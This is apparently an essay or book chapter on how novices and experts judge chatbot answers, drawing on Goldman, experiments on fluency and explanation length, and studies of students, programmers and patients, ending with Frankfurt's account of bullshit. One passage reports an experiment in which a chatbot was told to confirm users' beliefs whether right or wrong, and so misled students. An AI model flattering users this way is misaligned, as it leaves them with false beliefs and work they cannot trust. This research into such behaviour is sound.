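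**Agreement.** A user might ask a second chatbot. Goldman shows with a short calculation when this helps. Suppose that a chatbot endorses 80% of the true claims that people put to it and 20% of the false ones (invented figures again). Its endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the claim started at even odds, it now has an 80% chance of being true. A second chatbot's endorsement multiplies the odds by a further factor:

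P(second endorses | first endorses, claim true) / P(second endorses | first endorses, claim false)

If the second chatbot is equally accurate and errs independently, this factor is also 4, and the chance rises to 94%. If it copies the first, it endorses the claim whether true or false, so the factor is 1 and the chance stays at 80%. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them add nothing to his opinion. Even a follower who accepts only 40% of the guru's beliefs adds nothing if he accepts true and false ones at the same rate.

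Chatbots from different companies were trained on much of the same web text, so they may well share its mistakes. Their answers are still partly independent, but a user can't tell how independent they are on a given question.

Readers who can't check an answer can get some evidence about it by asking the model the same question again and seeing whether the answers match. In Kalai and colleagues' test of repeated answers, Gemini 3 Pro's second answer matched about 86% of its right first answers but only about 32% of its wrong ones. (These percentages are calculated from the drop in right and wrong answers when the model abstained after a mismatch.) The figures for GPT-5 are almost identical. A user who accepted only repeated answers to such questions would have an F/H of about 0.37, even with no knowledge of the subject. Repetition can't expose an error that the model makes every time, such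 as a popular misconception from its training text.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Most people can't predict a solar eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether the prediction was correct. Someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that it works again after a repair. In both cases, novices can eventually check a statement that they couldn't judge when it was made. If a person keeps getting such statements right, the novice can infer that this person knows something.

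This works for a chatbot when its advice has visible results, as with a fix for a broken printer, but not for the pond story, which no later event would expose. A novice who relies on personal experience in a field where errors stay hidden will count the errors they accepted as successes. The novice in the table accepts 945 of 1,000 answers from the model that is 90% accurate and 949 from the one that is 98% accurate, so the two models look almost the same to the novice, even though the first makes five times as many errors.

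Published error rates avoid this problem because someone who knows the right answers counted the errors. But they are averages over a particular set of questions, and a model can be very reliable on one subject and poor on another.

One of Goldman's examples fits a language model without search rather well. You are in a parked car with your eyes closed, and someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. You have reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is blindfolded and not facing the traffic. Unlike this man, who could be right only by luck, a model gets most common facts right. A closer match would be a blindfolded man who had read thousands of descriptions of the traffic on that street. He would often be right about the buses that pass every ten minutes but usually wrong about an unusual car, which he would describe just as readily.

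### Experiments on fluency, confidence and length

Goldman writes about the signs a novice would be justified in using. Experiments show that people also use signs unrelated to whether a claim is true.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on a white screen, and the others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at chance level and the easy-to-read ones true significantly more often. Reber and Schwarz conclude that how easily people process a statement affects whether they believe it, even if they haven't seen it more often than other statements.

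The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation. Repeating a statement has a larger effect, averaging about half a standard deviation across 70 studies. The colour of letters is also very different from a chatbot's prose, so the experiment supports only the general point that people can take ease of reading as a sign of truth. Because a chatbot's right and wrong answers are equally easy to read, this effect should make people believe more of both, which would raise both F and H in the formula.

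People can learn to treat ease of processing as a sign that a statement is false. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) first taught participants this association in two experiments. It was harder to teach when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast, and what participants learned from colour did not carry over to repetition. Readers could perhaps learn to distrust smooth prose, but they would need to find out which smooth statements were false, and novices rarely do. This distrust wouldn't help them much anyway, since a chatbot's true statements are just as smooth.

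In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 native English speakers in the United States each saw 40 questions with a real model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, with explanations by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. The researchers also computed the model's confidence from its word probabilities, but did not show this confidence to participants.

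One measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75–78%, and the participants' confidence only 59–60%. The models' internal confidence therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, most of which did not reach the people who read the explanations.

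In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations, which began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest gave just the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words.

Participants believed the confident wording more, as one would hope. But they also believed longer explanations more, even though the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence was higher for the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the briefest ones, a difference consistent with no effect. Steyvers and colleagues infer that people were processing the text shallowly and using its length as a cue.

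The participants understood the wording, but it was unrelated to accuracy because the researchers had assigned it without regard to the model's confidence. When the researchers later analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match that confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So a confident tone can help readers judge an answer, but only if it reflects how likely the answer is to be right.

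The participants who saw multiple-choice questions also chose their own answers after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The model did worse than usual on those questions, so their doubts had some basis, but they did not know enough to find a better answer.

These questions were much harder for the models than ordinary ones, because the researchers had deliberately included many on which the model was unsure. The models got only 50–63% right. All three models are now old. A newer model would make fewer errors, but that alone would not help readers spot them. The task may even have made participants more alert than most users, because it asked them to consider whether each answer might be wrong.

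### Explanations for wrong answers

An explanation gives readers premises to examine, so it seems to let them test the answer. Si and colleagues studied whether people can do this. They used 200 claims, half of them true, that other people had written from Wikipedia to fool fact-checkers. Each of 80 participants judged 20 claims. One group of 16 saw only the claims. Another group also saw a short paragraph in which ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, labeled the claim true or false and explained why, using passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

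ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. On those claims, participants who read its explanation judged correctly 87% of the time, compared with 61% for the group without help. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, participants who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 49% for the group without help. A third group, which read the Wikipedia passages instead, was right 54% of the time on these claims.

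The explanations did little to help people filter out the errors. In the formula, a is 0.78, H is 0.87 and F is 0.65, because participants accepted ChatGPT's verdict in 65% of the cases where it was wrong. About 17% of the verdicts they accepted were therefore wrong, compared with 22% if they had accepted every verdict.

Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. When asked for their reasons, many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the retrieved passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. A quotation is normally a good sign because it suggests that the writer has read the source. In these cases ChatGPT had been given the source, but either the quotation or the reasoning was still wrong.

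When the researchers asked ChatGPT to argue both for and against a claim, it could make a plausible case for the false side too. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins, with 2,326. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated both figures, while its argument against gave the same number of wins but correctly ranked him fifth. Someone who doesn't follow baseball has little basis for choosing between the two arguments.

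Si and colleagues also looked at how people resisted wrong explanations. The most common way, in 41% of these cases, was to notice that the explanation contradicted itself. One claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false but then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx, so a reader could see the contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes.

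With only 16 people in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, and GPT-3.5 made mistakes of this kind much more often than current models do. But when a model writes better, readers also lose the clue that worked best. Wen and colleagues saw this in their reading task after they trained a model on human approval.

Even people who are looking for errors can be misled by length and references. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had three members of their research team evaluate answers from four chatbots to 23 prompts, without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. The evaluators tended to treat dense answers and long lists of references as better, even when the references were irrelevant or unreliable. One complained that a reply was too brief to be fully justified, although the analysts on the team considered it clear and complete.

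Some prompts in the last set mentioned things that did not exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes that UNESCO had supposedly made in the field. None of the three evaluators objected to the list. When they scored an answer about planning a journey for relevance, one gave it the lowest score, one the middle score and one the highest.

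The study can't show how much length or references matter in general, because it had only three raters, all from one team, and no control group that read the same answers without those features. It is better evidence that such lapses occur than that they are common. But the raters were academics who work on digital communication and knew the study's purpose, so one might expect them to be harder to mislead than most users.

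### When a sign is worth using

A sign is informative if it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones, and a larger difference makes it more informative. If 90% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones include specific dates, a date should barely raise a reader's confidence in an answer.

Many of the signs in these experiments are worth using when the author is human. It takes years to learn to write like a cardiologist, and nearly everyone who learns to do it also learns a lot of cardiology. A long letter full of correct terminology is therefore decent evidence that its author knows the subject. It is understandable that readers apply this rule to a chatbot, since it has worked well for them with people. But a language model learns style much more easily than facts that few texts mention, so it can use the right terminology and still get the facts wrong.

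Training can also make a sign of accuracy less reliable. If raters prefer answers with statistics because accurate writers tend to use them, a model trained on their ratings learns to include statistics, even invented ones like those that misled a rater in Wen and colleagues' study.

Some signs give readers reason to doubt an answer, but their absence is little reason to trust it. A contradiction is strong evidence that something in the answer is wrong, but a consistent answer may still be invented. Admissions of ignorance are similar. On the short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.5 was right about 55% of the time when it chose to answer, compared with perhaps a quarter of the time when it had to guess at questions it would have declined. So this model's refusals did indicate harder questions, but the answers it chose to give were still wrong almost half the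 time. Users can infer even less from a model's decision to answer if it hardly ever declines.

The question can be a better guide to an answer's reliability than the answer is. Models are least reliable on facts that few texts mention, and a reader can sometimes recognise such a fact without knowing the field. Anyone can guess that more web pages give the years of John Major's premiership than describe his garden parties, and so trust a model more on the dates. But this takes some sense of what people write about. A patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together may not know whether the answer is in every pharmacology textbook or in a single case report, and the chatbot's reply could look the same either way.

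## What studies of novices and experts show

A pharmacist can compare a chatbot's reply about two medicines with what she already knows. Her customer can't, so the customer seems easier to mislead. Because pharmacists may believe wrong answers too, testing this requires comparing people with different levels of knowledge. Researchers have to measure how much people know, give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong answers, and see whether the better-informed people accept fewer of the wrong ones. They also have to count the right answers that people reject, since someone who distrusts everything will accept few errors without being any good at spotting them.

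Few studies meet all these conditions. Some recruit only novices, some ask people how much they know instead of testing them, and some show only right answers. The studies that come closest are about students, probably because a physics or statistics problem has an undisputed answer and a teacher knows which students have covered the material.

### Students of physics and statistics

Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, surveyed 102 first- and second-year physics students. The students read three mechanics questions and estimated how many points out of six they would have scored on each in an exam. They then rated four answers to each question, all labelled as ChatGPT's. Three of the four came from the January 2023 version of ChatGPT and were wrong, incomplete or misleading. The researchers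 wrote the fourth, which was correct, in the same style.

On the two easier questions, the students rated the correct answer as the most accurate. The more they thought they knew about a question, the larger the gap between their ratings of the correct answer and of ChatGPT's answers. The hardest question asked why scraps of paper gather at the center of the bottom of a glass of water after someone stirs it. (Friction slows the water at the bottom, so the higher pressure near the wall pushes this slow layer and the scraps inwards.) Most of the students had never seen this problem, and they rated one of ChatGPT's answers as highly as the correct one. On all the questions, they saw little difference in language quality between right and wrong answers.

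We would expect this result if knowledge helps people spot errors. The same students did well on familiar material and badly on unfamiliar material, so differences in how careful people are can't explain it. But the third question was also harder in itself, because it required combining several concepts. Most students had seen the first question and its solution a few weeks earlier, so some may simply have recognised the right answer. The students also estimated their own knowledge, which people tend to overestimate.

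For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and had it make specific factual errors about the topics people were learning. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, also had an online textbook and a search engine. They could report a problem with a button under each reply, and they earned a small bonus for doing so. According to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a Stevens News article from Li's university, learners had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, and those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60–66% in a group whose chatbot made none.

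Learners who started with less knowledge of statistics lost more accuracy when the chatbot misled them. However, the article doesn't link knowledge to reporting the chatbot's errors. It links fewer reports to having less experience with chatbots and to not being a native English speaker. One possible explanation is that a learner who already knows the right formula can overlook the chatbot's mistake, or not bother to report it, and still solve the problem.

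Some participants said they checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed. A statistician could use this rule quite safely, but a beginner has few beliefs that a reply could contradict, and some of those are wrong. Other participants accepted replies without checking because they were new to the topic and assumed the chatbot knew better.

### Comparing groups across studies

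Two other studies of physics problems have no comparison group, but they can still be compared with other studies because they report how often people accepted right and wrong answers. In *Unreflected Acceptance* (2023), students solved physics problems with ChatGPT and judged its answers, which expert physicists also rated. The students judged 47% of the answers correct, while the experts judged about 22% correct.

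The paper gives a "false-positive rate" of 57% and describes it as the share of all answers that students accepted and experts rejected. That can't be right, because the students accepted only 47% of all answers. The figures are consistent if 57% is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Since the students accepted 91% of the right answers, they must have accepted about 35% of the wrong ones. More than half of the answers they accepted were wrong, mainly because 78% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. The students still did much better than if they had accepted every answer.

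In the second study, *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four solutions by GPT-5.1 to multiple-choice questions on mechanics and electromagnetism. Two solutions were right and two were wrong. All the students had taken or were taking a relevant course. They accepted a wrong solution 6 times out of 76 and rejected a right one 16 times out of 76.

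The table compares these results with those of two experiments on people without special knowledge: the fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, and the study by Steyvers and colleagues, which used multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The last column gives the ratio F/H introduced earlier, the share of wrong answers accepted divided by the share of right answers accepted, so lower values are better. The figures for the academic questions and for the wrong answers in the 2023 physics study are estimates calculated from other published figures.

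| Who judged | Model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, academic questions | GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 | 77% | 86% | 0.9 |
| Participants checking claims based on Wikipedia | GPT-3.5 | 65% | 87% | 0.75 |
| Students solving physics problems | ChatGPT in 2023 | 35% | 91% | 0.4 |
| Engineering students with coursework | GPT-5.1 | 8% | 79% | 0.1 |

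People who had studied the subject filtered out far more errors. This agrees with Dahlkemper and colleagues' result, but it is weak evidence by itself because the groups judged different questions and different models. The Wikipedia claims were deliberately deceptive, while the engineering students saw questions about basic concepts and could work out their own answers before comparing them with the model's.

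The engineering students' result is still impressive because they caught 92% of the errors, which a user who asked twice and compared the replies would probably have missed. When Deutsch and Oca asked GPT-5.1 each of the two questions 100 times, it gave the same wrong answer in most trials. Someone who has learned the physics can check the model's answer against that knowledge instead.

Experts can also notice different kinds of mistakes. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists examined a model's answers to scholarly questions, and several pointed out answers that got a basic scientific principle wrong or conflated two technical concepts. A reader who doesn't know the difference between the two concepts can't see that the answer has conflated them. The paper also found that some wrong answers included background or speculation that hid the main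 error and made it harder to check.

### Programmers

Programmers can miss errors in ChatGPT's answers even when they can run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) studied ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. About half of the answers contained an error. Twelve programmers then compared 56 pairs of answers, each with one from ChatGPT and one from a human. They failed to identify wrong answers 39% of the time, even though all of them had copied or tested code from at least one answer.

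Running a program doesn't immediately expose most of these errors. Only 2% of ChatGPT's coding errors were syntax errors, which usually stop a program from running. Nearly half were logic errors, and many others involved a wrong or nonexistent software library. ChatGPT's answers also often misread the question and correctly explained something else, which a programmer can catch only by knowing what the person needed.

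Six of the 12 programmers blamed their failures on a lack of expertise, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between expertise in the topic and the errors people overlooked. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that knowing less makes people easier to mislead, but it is limited because a test with so few people and answers could easily have missed a large effect. All the participants were also programmers, so the study compared different levels of knowledge only within their own field. As a group, they rated the human answers clearly higher for correctness (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for ChatGPT's), so they were not completely misled. ChatGPT has also changed so much since 2023 that the 39% figure is weak evidence about current models.

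In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied 24 people with much less experience, undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning and came mostly from an introductory course. Each student tried to fix two programs that were supposed to sort data into two classes, such as people with high and low incomes. The researchers had planted four conceptual errors in each program. Students had 10–15 minutes per program and could ask a chatbot for help. For one program, the chatbot had instructions to support the user's beliefs, right or wrong, while for the other it had no such instructions and generally corrected mistakes. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1.

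The researchers scored the repaired programs on a scale where 0% was the performance of the faulty version and 100% was that of a version with every error fixed. Students improved the programs by an average of 49% with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, and the 5% gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

On a test of college-level computer science, the agreeable chatbot scored 82% and the corrective one 80%, so the problem lay in its exchanges with students rather than in its accuracy on the subject. Students brought misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to a similar extent. But the agreeable chatbot confirmed the misconceptions and helped students work on problems the program didn't have. One student asked about such a problem, received irrelevant code, and spent several more turns trying to get it to run. The student said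 afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

An expert would have been less likely to suggest the wrong problem. So a novice using the same model can be worse at judging its answers, and may also get worse answers by asking worse questions. In pilot tests, the two chatbots behaved much more alike when users asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code. The researchers therefore had participants write down their own theories first and encouraged them to start from these, which made the effect of agreement easier to see. A novice who admits to having no idea may get better help than one who confidently offers a mistaken theory.

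Few of the students realised what was happening. Twelve noticed no difference between the chatbots, and another five noticed one but attributed it to something else, such as tone or formatting. They rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. Some who had noticed a difference blamed themselves, including one who thought the agreeable chatbot had been less useful because their own questions were uninformed.

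The study shows that a chatbot can easily mislead novices, but it included no experts, so it can't show whether novices are misled more than experts. Bo and colleagues gave the students a five-question test of machine learning, but the scores did not significantly predict how accurate the students' beliefs were after using the chatbots. Familiarity with the field also did not predict who noticed the agreeableness. Both results come from a small group in which nobody knew a great deal, so we can't infer from them how a professional would have done. The setting was also artificial, because a third model that had the solutions identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbots. An ordinary chatbot has no such help, so it might correct fewer mistakes than the corrective version did.

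Studies disagree on whether experienced programmers gain more from a model than novices do. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) reviews several of these studies. In one, people with more programming experience benefited significantly more. Another found no significant difference, and in a third the model made experts perform worse. According to the review, experts tend to inspect data more closely and verify assumptions that novices often leave unchecked, while some novices keep rewording their requests without getting closer to a solution. The experts' habits should help them catch errors, but they have less to contribute when a model already does the work well.

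### Medical answers

Laypeople often ask about their health, and they can rarely check the answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. Four physicians judged whether each of the model's answers was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). In three experiments with a total of 300 laypeople, the researchers then showed participants a selection of doctors' answers, high-rated model answers and low-rated model answers.

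In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer. They were right 50–53% of the time, which is about chance, and were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In later experiments, participants rated the low-accuracy model answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were about as inclined to follow the advice in them. Some of this advice was potentially harmful or would have led people to seek medical care they didn't need.

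The physicians evidently saw problems that the laypeople didn't, but the study can't measure how large the difference was, because it defined accuracy as the physicians' verdict and so could never count them as misled. The low-accuracy category also included answers with one "yes" and three "maybes", so some of these answers were doubtful rather than plainly wrong. The doctors' answers were also easy to match, since some were hurried and full of typing errors, and participants found the model's answers easier to understand. Rating a doubtful but readable answer as highly as a correct but confusing one is still a mistake, but it is more understandable than the comparison first suggests.

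The physicians rated the model's answers significantly higher when they didn't know where the answers came from, so medical training did not make them judge by content alone. The stated source also biased laypeople, who trusted the model's accurate answers more when told that a doctor had given them.

The physicians rated 44% of the model's answers as low-accuracy, a far higher share than one would expect from a leading model in 2026. Patients today should therefore see such answers less often, but the experiment gives no reason to think that patients have become better at recognising them.

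Research on earlier AI tools offers a better comparison of beginners and experienced doctors. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) summarise research from 2021 on radiologists who received advice from a diagnostic system. Novices were more likely to follow incorrect advice. Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, and those who dismissed the system's advice were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis. These findings support the claim about novices, although they predate ChatGPT and a radiologist looking at a scan has direct evidence that someone reading a chatbot's prose lacks.

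### Knowledge, effort and difficulty

None of these studies assigned knowledge at random. People who take physics courses differ from people who don't in many ways besides knowing physics, such as how carefully they read an equation. An experiment could avoid this by teaching half of a group the relevant topic and the other half something unrelated, then giving everyone the same answers to judge. Until someone does this, comparing how the same people judge answers to familiar and unfamiliar questions, as in Dahlkemper and colleagues' survey, best controls for such differences.

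People who don't try to find errors can appear to lack the knowledge to find them. Li and colleagues paid participants to report errors and gave them a textbook, yet most errors still went unreported. This suggests that motivation isn't the whole explanation, although the bonus was small and the participants also had practice problems to finish. The lawyers who filed six invented cases made too little effort to check them, so their legal knowledge didn't protect them.

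Cases like this are poor evidence of how easily lawyers in general are misled. An invented citation becomes known when a judge or an opponent tries to find it, but nobody records the ones a careful lawyer deletes from a draft. For the same reason, a count of court filings can't show whether people who represent themselves are easier to mislead than lawyers. That would also require knowing how many people in each group used a chatbot and how often its citations were wrong.

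Time pressure probably widens the gap between experts and novices. Dahlkemper and colleagues designed their survey to fit into half an hour at the end of a lecture, and students had to rate 12 answers on five criteria each. Someone who knows the solution can judge an answer in seconds, but someone who doesn't may need to work through the problem first. With more time, some of the students who misjudged the answer about the paper scraps might have worked it out. In everyday use people choose how long to spend, but they usually turn to a chatbot to save time, so a hurried survey may be more realistic than an untimed one.

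How hard a question is depends partly on what the person answering it knows. The question about the stirred glass would be easy for someone who had studied fluid dynamics. But researchers can give the same question to people with different training. Deutsch and Oca could have learned much more from their four questions if they had also put them to students who had never taken physics. If those students had accepted most of the wrong solutions, coursework would probably explain the low rate among the engineers. If they had accepted few, the errors must have been easy to see.

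The evidence is inconsistent on whether experience with chatbots, as opposed to knowledge of the subject, helps people avoid being misled. In Li and colleagues' study, people who had used chatbots less were less likely to report errors. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the agreeable chatbot did less harm to frequent users' beliefs. But among Deutsch and Oca's engineering students, those who used AI more often were worse at judging the solutions (a correlation of −0.36). Frequent users may have become less critical, or students who were weaker at physics may have used AI more. The survey data are consistent with either explanation, and each student gave only four answers, so a single lapse changes a student's score by a quarter.

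The results from 2023 are the most likely to be out of date, because they depend on the errors that ChatGPT made then. Li and colleagues' result depends less on a particular model, because they wrote the errors themselves. The comparison in Bo and colleagues' experiment also depends less on the model, because they changed how the chatbot responded to a misconception but kept the same underlying model. Deutsch and Oca used real errors by a recent model, but they presented each question as a screenshot, and GPT-5.1 got only 76% of the mechanics trials and 57% of the electromagnetism trials right. Some of its errors may have come from misreading diagrams, which a student can often notice by looking at the diagram again.

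### When people reject good advice

The engineering students rejected right solutions far more often than they accepted wrong ones. On one of the electromagnetism questions, 12 of the 38 rejected a correct solution. They sometimes lacked the knowledge to judge the solutions they criticized. Whether such caution does more harm than good depends on how often the model errs. In the survey, half of the solutions were wrong, so caution helped. If the model had been right 98% of the time, students with the same habits would have rejected about ten correct solutions for every wrong one they caught.

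People who consider themselves experts may become less receptive to advice the longer they receive it. In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, participants made a series of personal finance decisions with advice from an AI. The advice was always appropriate, but participants never found out whether they or the AI had been right. Those who thought they knew a lot about finance accepted the advice less as the experiment went on. Bad advice could not explain this, so the researchers attribute it to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's recommendations with one's own judgment. They cite a hospital study in which radiologists in two of three departments found this effort so burdensome that they stopped using the AI's input.

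Wolczynski and colleagues also tested an AI that withheld its advice on some decisions, chosen at random. Self-described experts accepted more of the advice it did give, while people with little confidence in their financial knowledge tended to accept less. The experiment did not measure how much either group actually knew. Feeling expert probably makes people overrule an adviser, but they benefit from doing so only if they know the subject. People who feel expert without that knowledge would reject good advice.

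Novices can also reject good advice. One student in Bo and colleagues' experiment believed that a model with only six input features couldn't be overfitting, which means learning its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. The corrective chatbot explained that this was wrong, but the student judged the content of the explanation against the false belief and ignored it. The student later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because it had insisted on the point.

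In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026), 20 students asked a chatbot, in most cases a small version of GPT-5.4, to solve a physics problem and then judged the result. All 20 solutions were correct. Students who had solved some or all of the problem themselves checked the signs, the units and the logic of the procedure. One student refused to accept the solution because they hadn't understood the integration, and another wanted the chatbot to go through the steps until they were clear. These responses are sensible for someone trying to learn physics. But a person who only needs a correct answer, and who rejects everything they can't follow, will get little use from a model on the subjects where they most need help.

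### Novices who gain anyway

People who are easily misled by a model can still do better with it than without it. Someone who accepts every answer will be right exactly as often as the model is, so they gain whenever the model is right more often than they would be alone. In multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-3.5 got 52% of its questions right, and the participants, who chose their own answers after reading the model's, got 51%. In earlier research that the paper cites, online workers without special knowledge scored 35% on similar questions. If the comparison is fair, access to the model raised people's scores by about 16 percentage points, even though they were bad at spotting its errors.

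On the questions where the participants overruled the model, they did slightly worse than it did. A novice who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another error, whereas an expert can usually correct it.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gain on difficult specialist tasks. Novices who could use several leading models of 2025 were about four times as accurate as novices who had only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9 times. Experts without models had attempted four of the eight sets of tasks, and the novices with models outperformed them on three. However, the experts had 15–30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who can't check a model's answers should never use one.

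Li and colleagues' study shows how the gain can disappear. Their chatbot's errors concerned the topics in the practice problems, and learners who encountered these errors did less than half as well as those whose chatbot made none. A novice's results therefore depend heavily on whether the model is right about the particular thing they need. An average gain over many questions doesn't help a patient who asks a single question about two medicines and gets a wrong answer.

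In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often did better alone than the novices did using them. The researchers conclude that the novices weren't getting the best available answers out of the models. Some may have rejected correct answers, like the student who was sure about overfitting, and others may have asked questions that misdirected the model. Better models will help people who copy their answers more than people who overrule them or ask for help with the wrong problem.

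## Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit

The usual definition of bullshit comes from *On Bullshit* (2005), a short book by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who first published it as an essay in 1986. The definition depends on the speaker's attitude to the truth, so whether a wrong answer about two medicines is bullshit depends on whether its author lied, made an honest mistake or didn't care. A patient who believes the answer is in the same danger in all three cases.

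Frankfurt concludes that a liar has to attend to the truth in order to hide it. If a man with empty pockets convinces someone that he has twenty dollars in one of them, his listener ends up with two false beliefs, one about the pocket and one about what the man thinks is in it. To tell this lie, the man needs a belief about whether the money is there, and to tell it well he also has to fit it to other facts, such as whether the listener just saw him fail to pay for lunch.

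A bullshitter doesn't need an opinion about whether what he says is true. Frankfurt describes a Fourth of July orator who talks about the Founding Fathers and the divine guidance they received. The orator wants the audience to see him as a patriot with deep feelings about his country, and he picks his sentences for that effect rather than to change anyone's beliefs about American history. He hides that he is trying neither to report the truth nor to conceal it.

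Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy of the real thing but is still fake because of how it was made.

### The same sentence said four ways

The philosopher Kotzee gives two main reasons why people say something false. Either they are mistaken, or they say it deliberately, knowing it is false. Frankfurt's bullshitter fits neither case. To see the difference, imagine a visiting politician who tells a crowd that their town has the lowest crime rate in the county.

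| Version | What she believes | Is the sentence true? | Why she says it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest statement | She has read the latest police figures, which put the town lowest | Yes | To inform the crowd |
| Honest mistake | She has read last year's figures and doesn't know that the town has since slipped to third | No | To inform the crowd |
| Lie | She knows that the town is third | No | To make the crowd believe that it is lowest |
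| Bullshit | She has no idea, and found the line in her speech | Perhaps | To seem fond of the town |

The crowd hears the same words in each case. A resident who looks up the figures may find that the sentence is false, but he can't tell from them whether she was lying, mistaken or bullshitting. She may have been bullshitting even if the sentence is true.

Andreas Stokke, a philosopher at Uppsala University, sums up Frankfurt's view in four claims:

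1. The bullshitter is indifferent to whether what she says is true.
2. She is indifferent to what her audience believes.
3. She intends to make the audience think that she isn't bullshitting.
4. Bullshitting and lying are incompatible.

The bullshitting politician fits all four claims. She doesn't care whether the crime rate is low or whether the crowd believes it is, as long as people think she means what she says. But critics have offered counterexamples to each claim, and some of the best come from Frankfurt's own book.

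### Is bullshit worse than lying?

Frankfurt calls bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". In his view, honest people and liars both respond to the facts as they understand them, though with opposite aims. The bullshitter ignores the facts, and someone who does this too often may lose the habit of paying attention to them.

This argument is mainly about what bullshitting does to the speaker. It is plausible, but Frankfurt offers no evidence for it, and a habitual liar might also lose track of the facts.

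A listener who believes everything can be better off with a bullshitter than with a liar. Suppose someone asks whether each of many pairs of medicines is safe to take together, and half of the pairs are. A well-informed liar who always lies gets every answer wrong, while a bullshitter who says whatever comes to mind gets about half of them right.

If the listener finds out what each of them is like, the liar becomes more useful to her than the bullshitter. She can learn the truth by believing the opposite of what the liar says, but she learns nothing from the bullshitter's answers, because he is as likely to call a pair safe when it is dangerous as when it is safe. So bullshit is worse evidence than a lie, though a lie does more harm to someone who trusts it. Few real liars lie every time, so a listener can rarely get the truth by reversing their answers.

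Bullshit may do more damage in total because it has fewer constraints. A liar has to make a particular falsehood fit the truths around it, whereas a bullshitter is willing to invent the context too. People also tend to forgive bullshit more easily than lies. But Frankfurt doesn't claim that bullshitting is always easier than lying, or that there is proportionally more of it than there used to be.

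Frankfurt claims that bullshit is "unavoidable" when circumstances require people to talk without knowing what they are talking about. This seems too strong, because someone who cares about the truth can say that she doesn't know, or make a guess and say that it is one. Bullshit becomes hard to avoid only when those replies are unacceptable, as they often are for a politician in an interview.

### Does a bullshitter have to deceive anyone?

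Frankfurt develops his definition from a story about Ludwig Wittgenstein. In the 1930s Wittgenstein visited his friend Fania Pascal, who had just had her tonsils out, and she told him that she felt "just like a dog that has been run over". He was disgusted, and replied that she didn't know what such a dog feels like.

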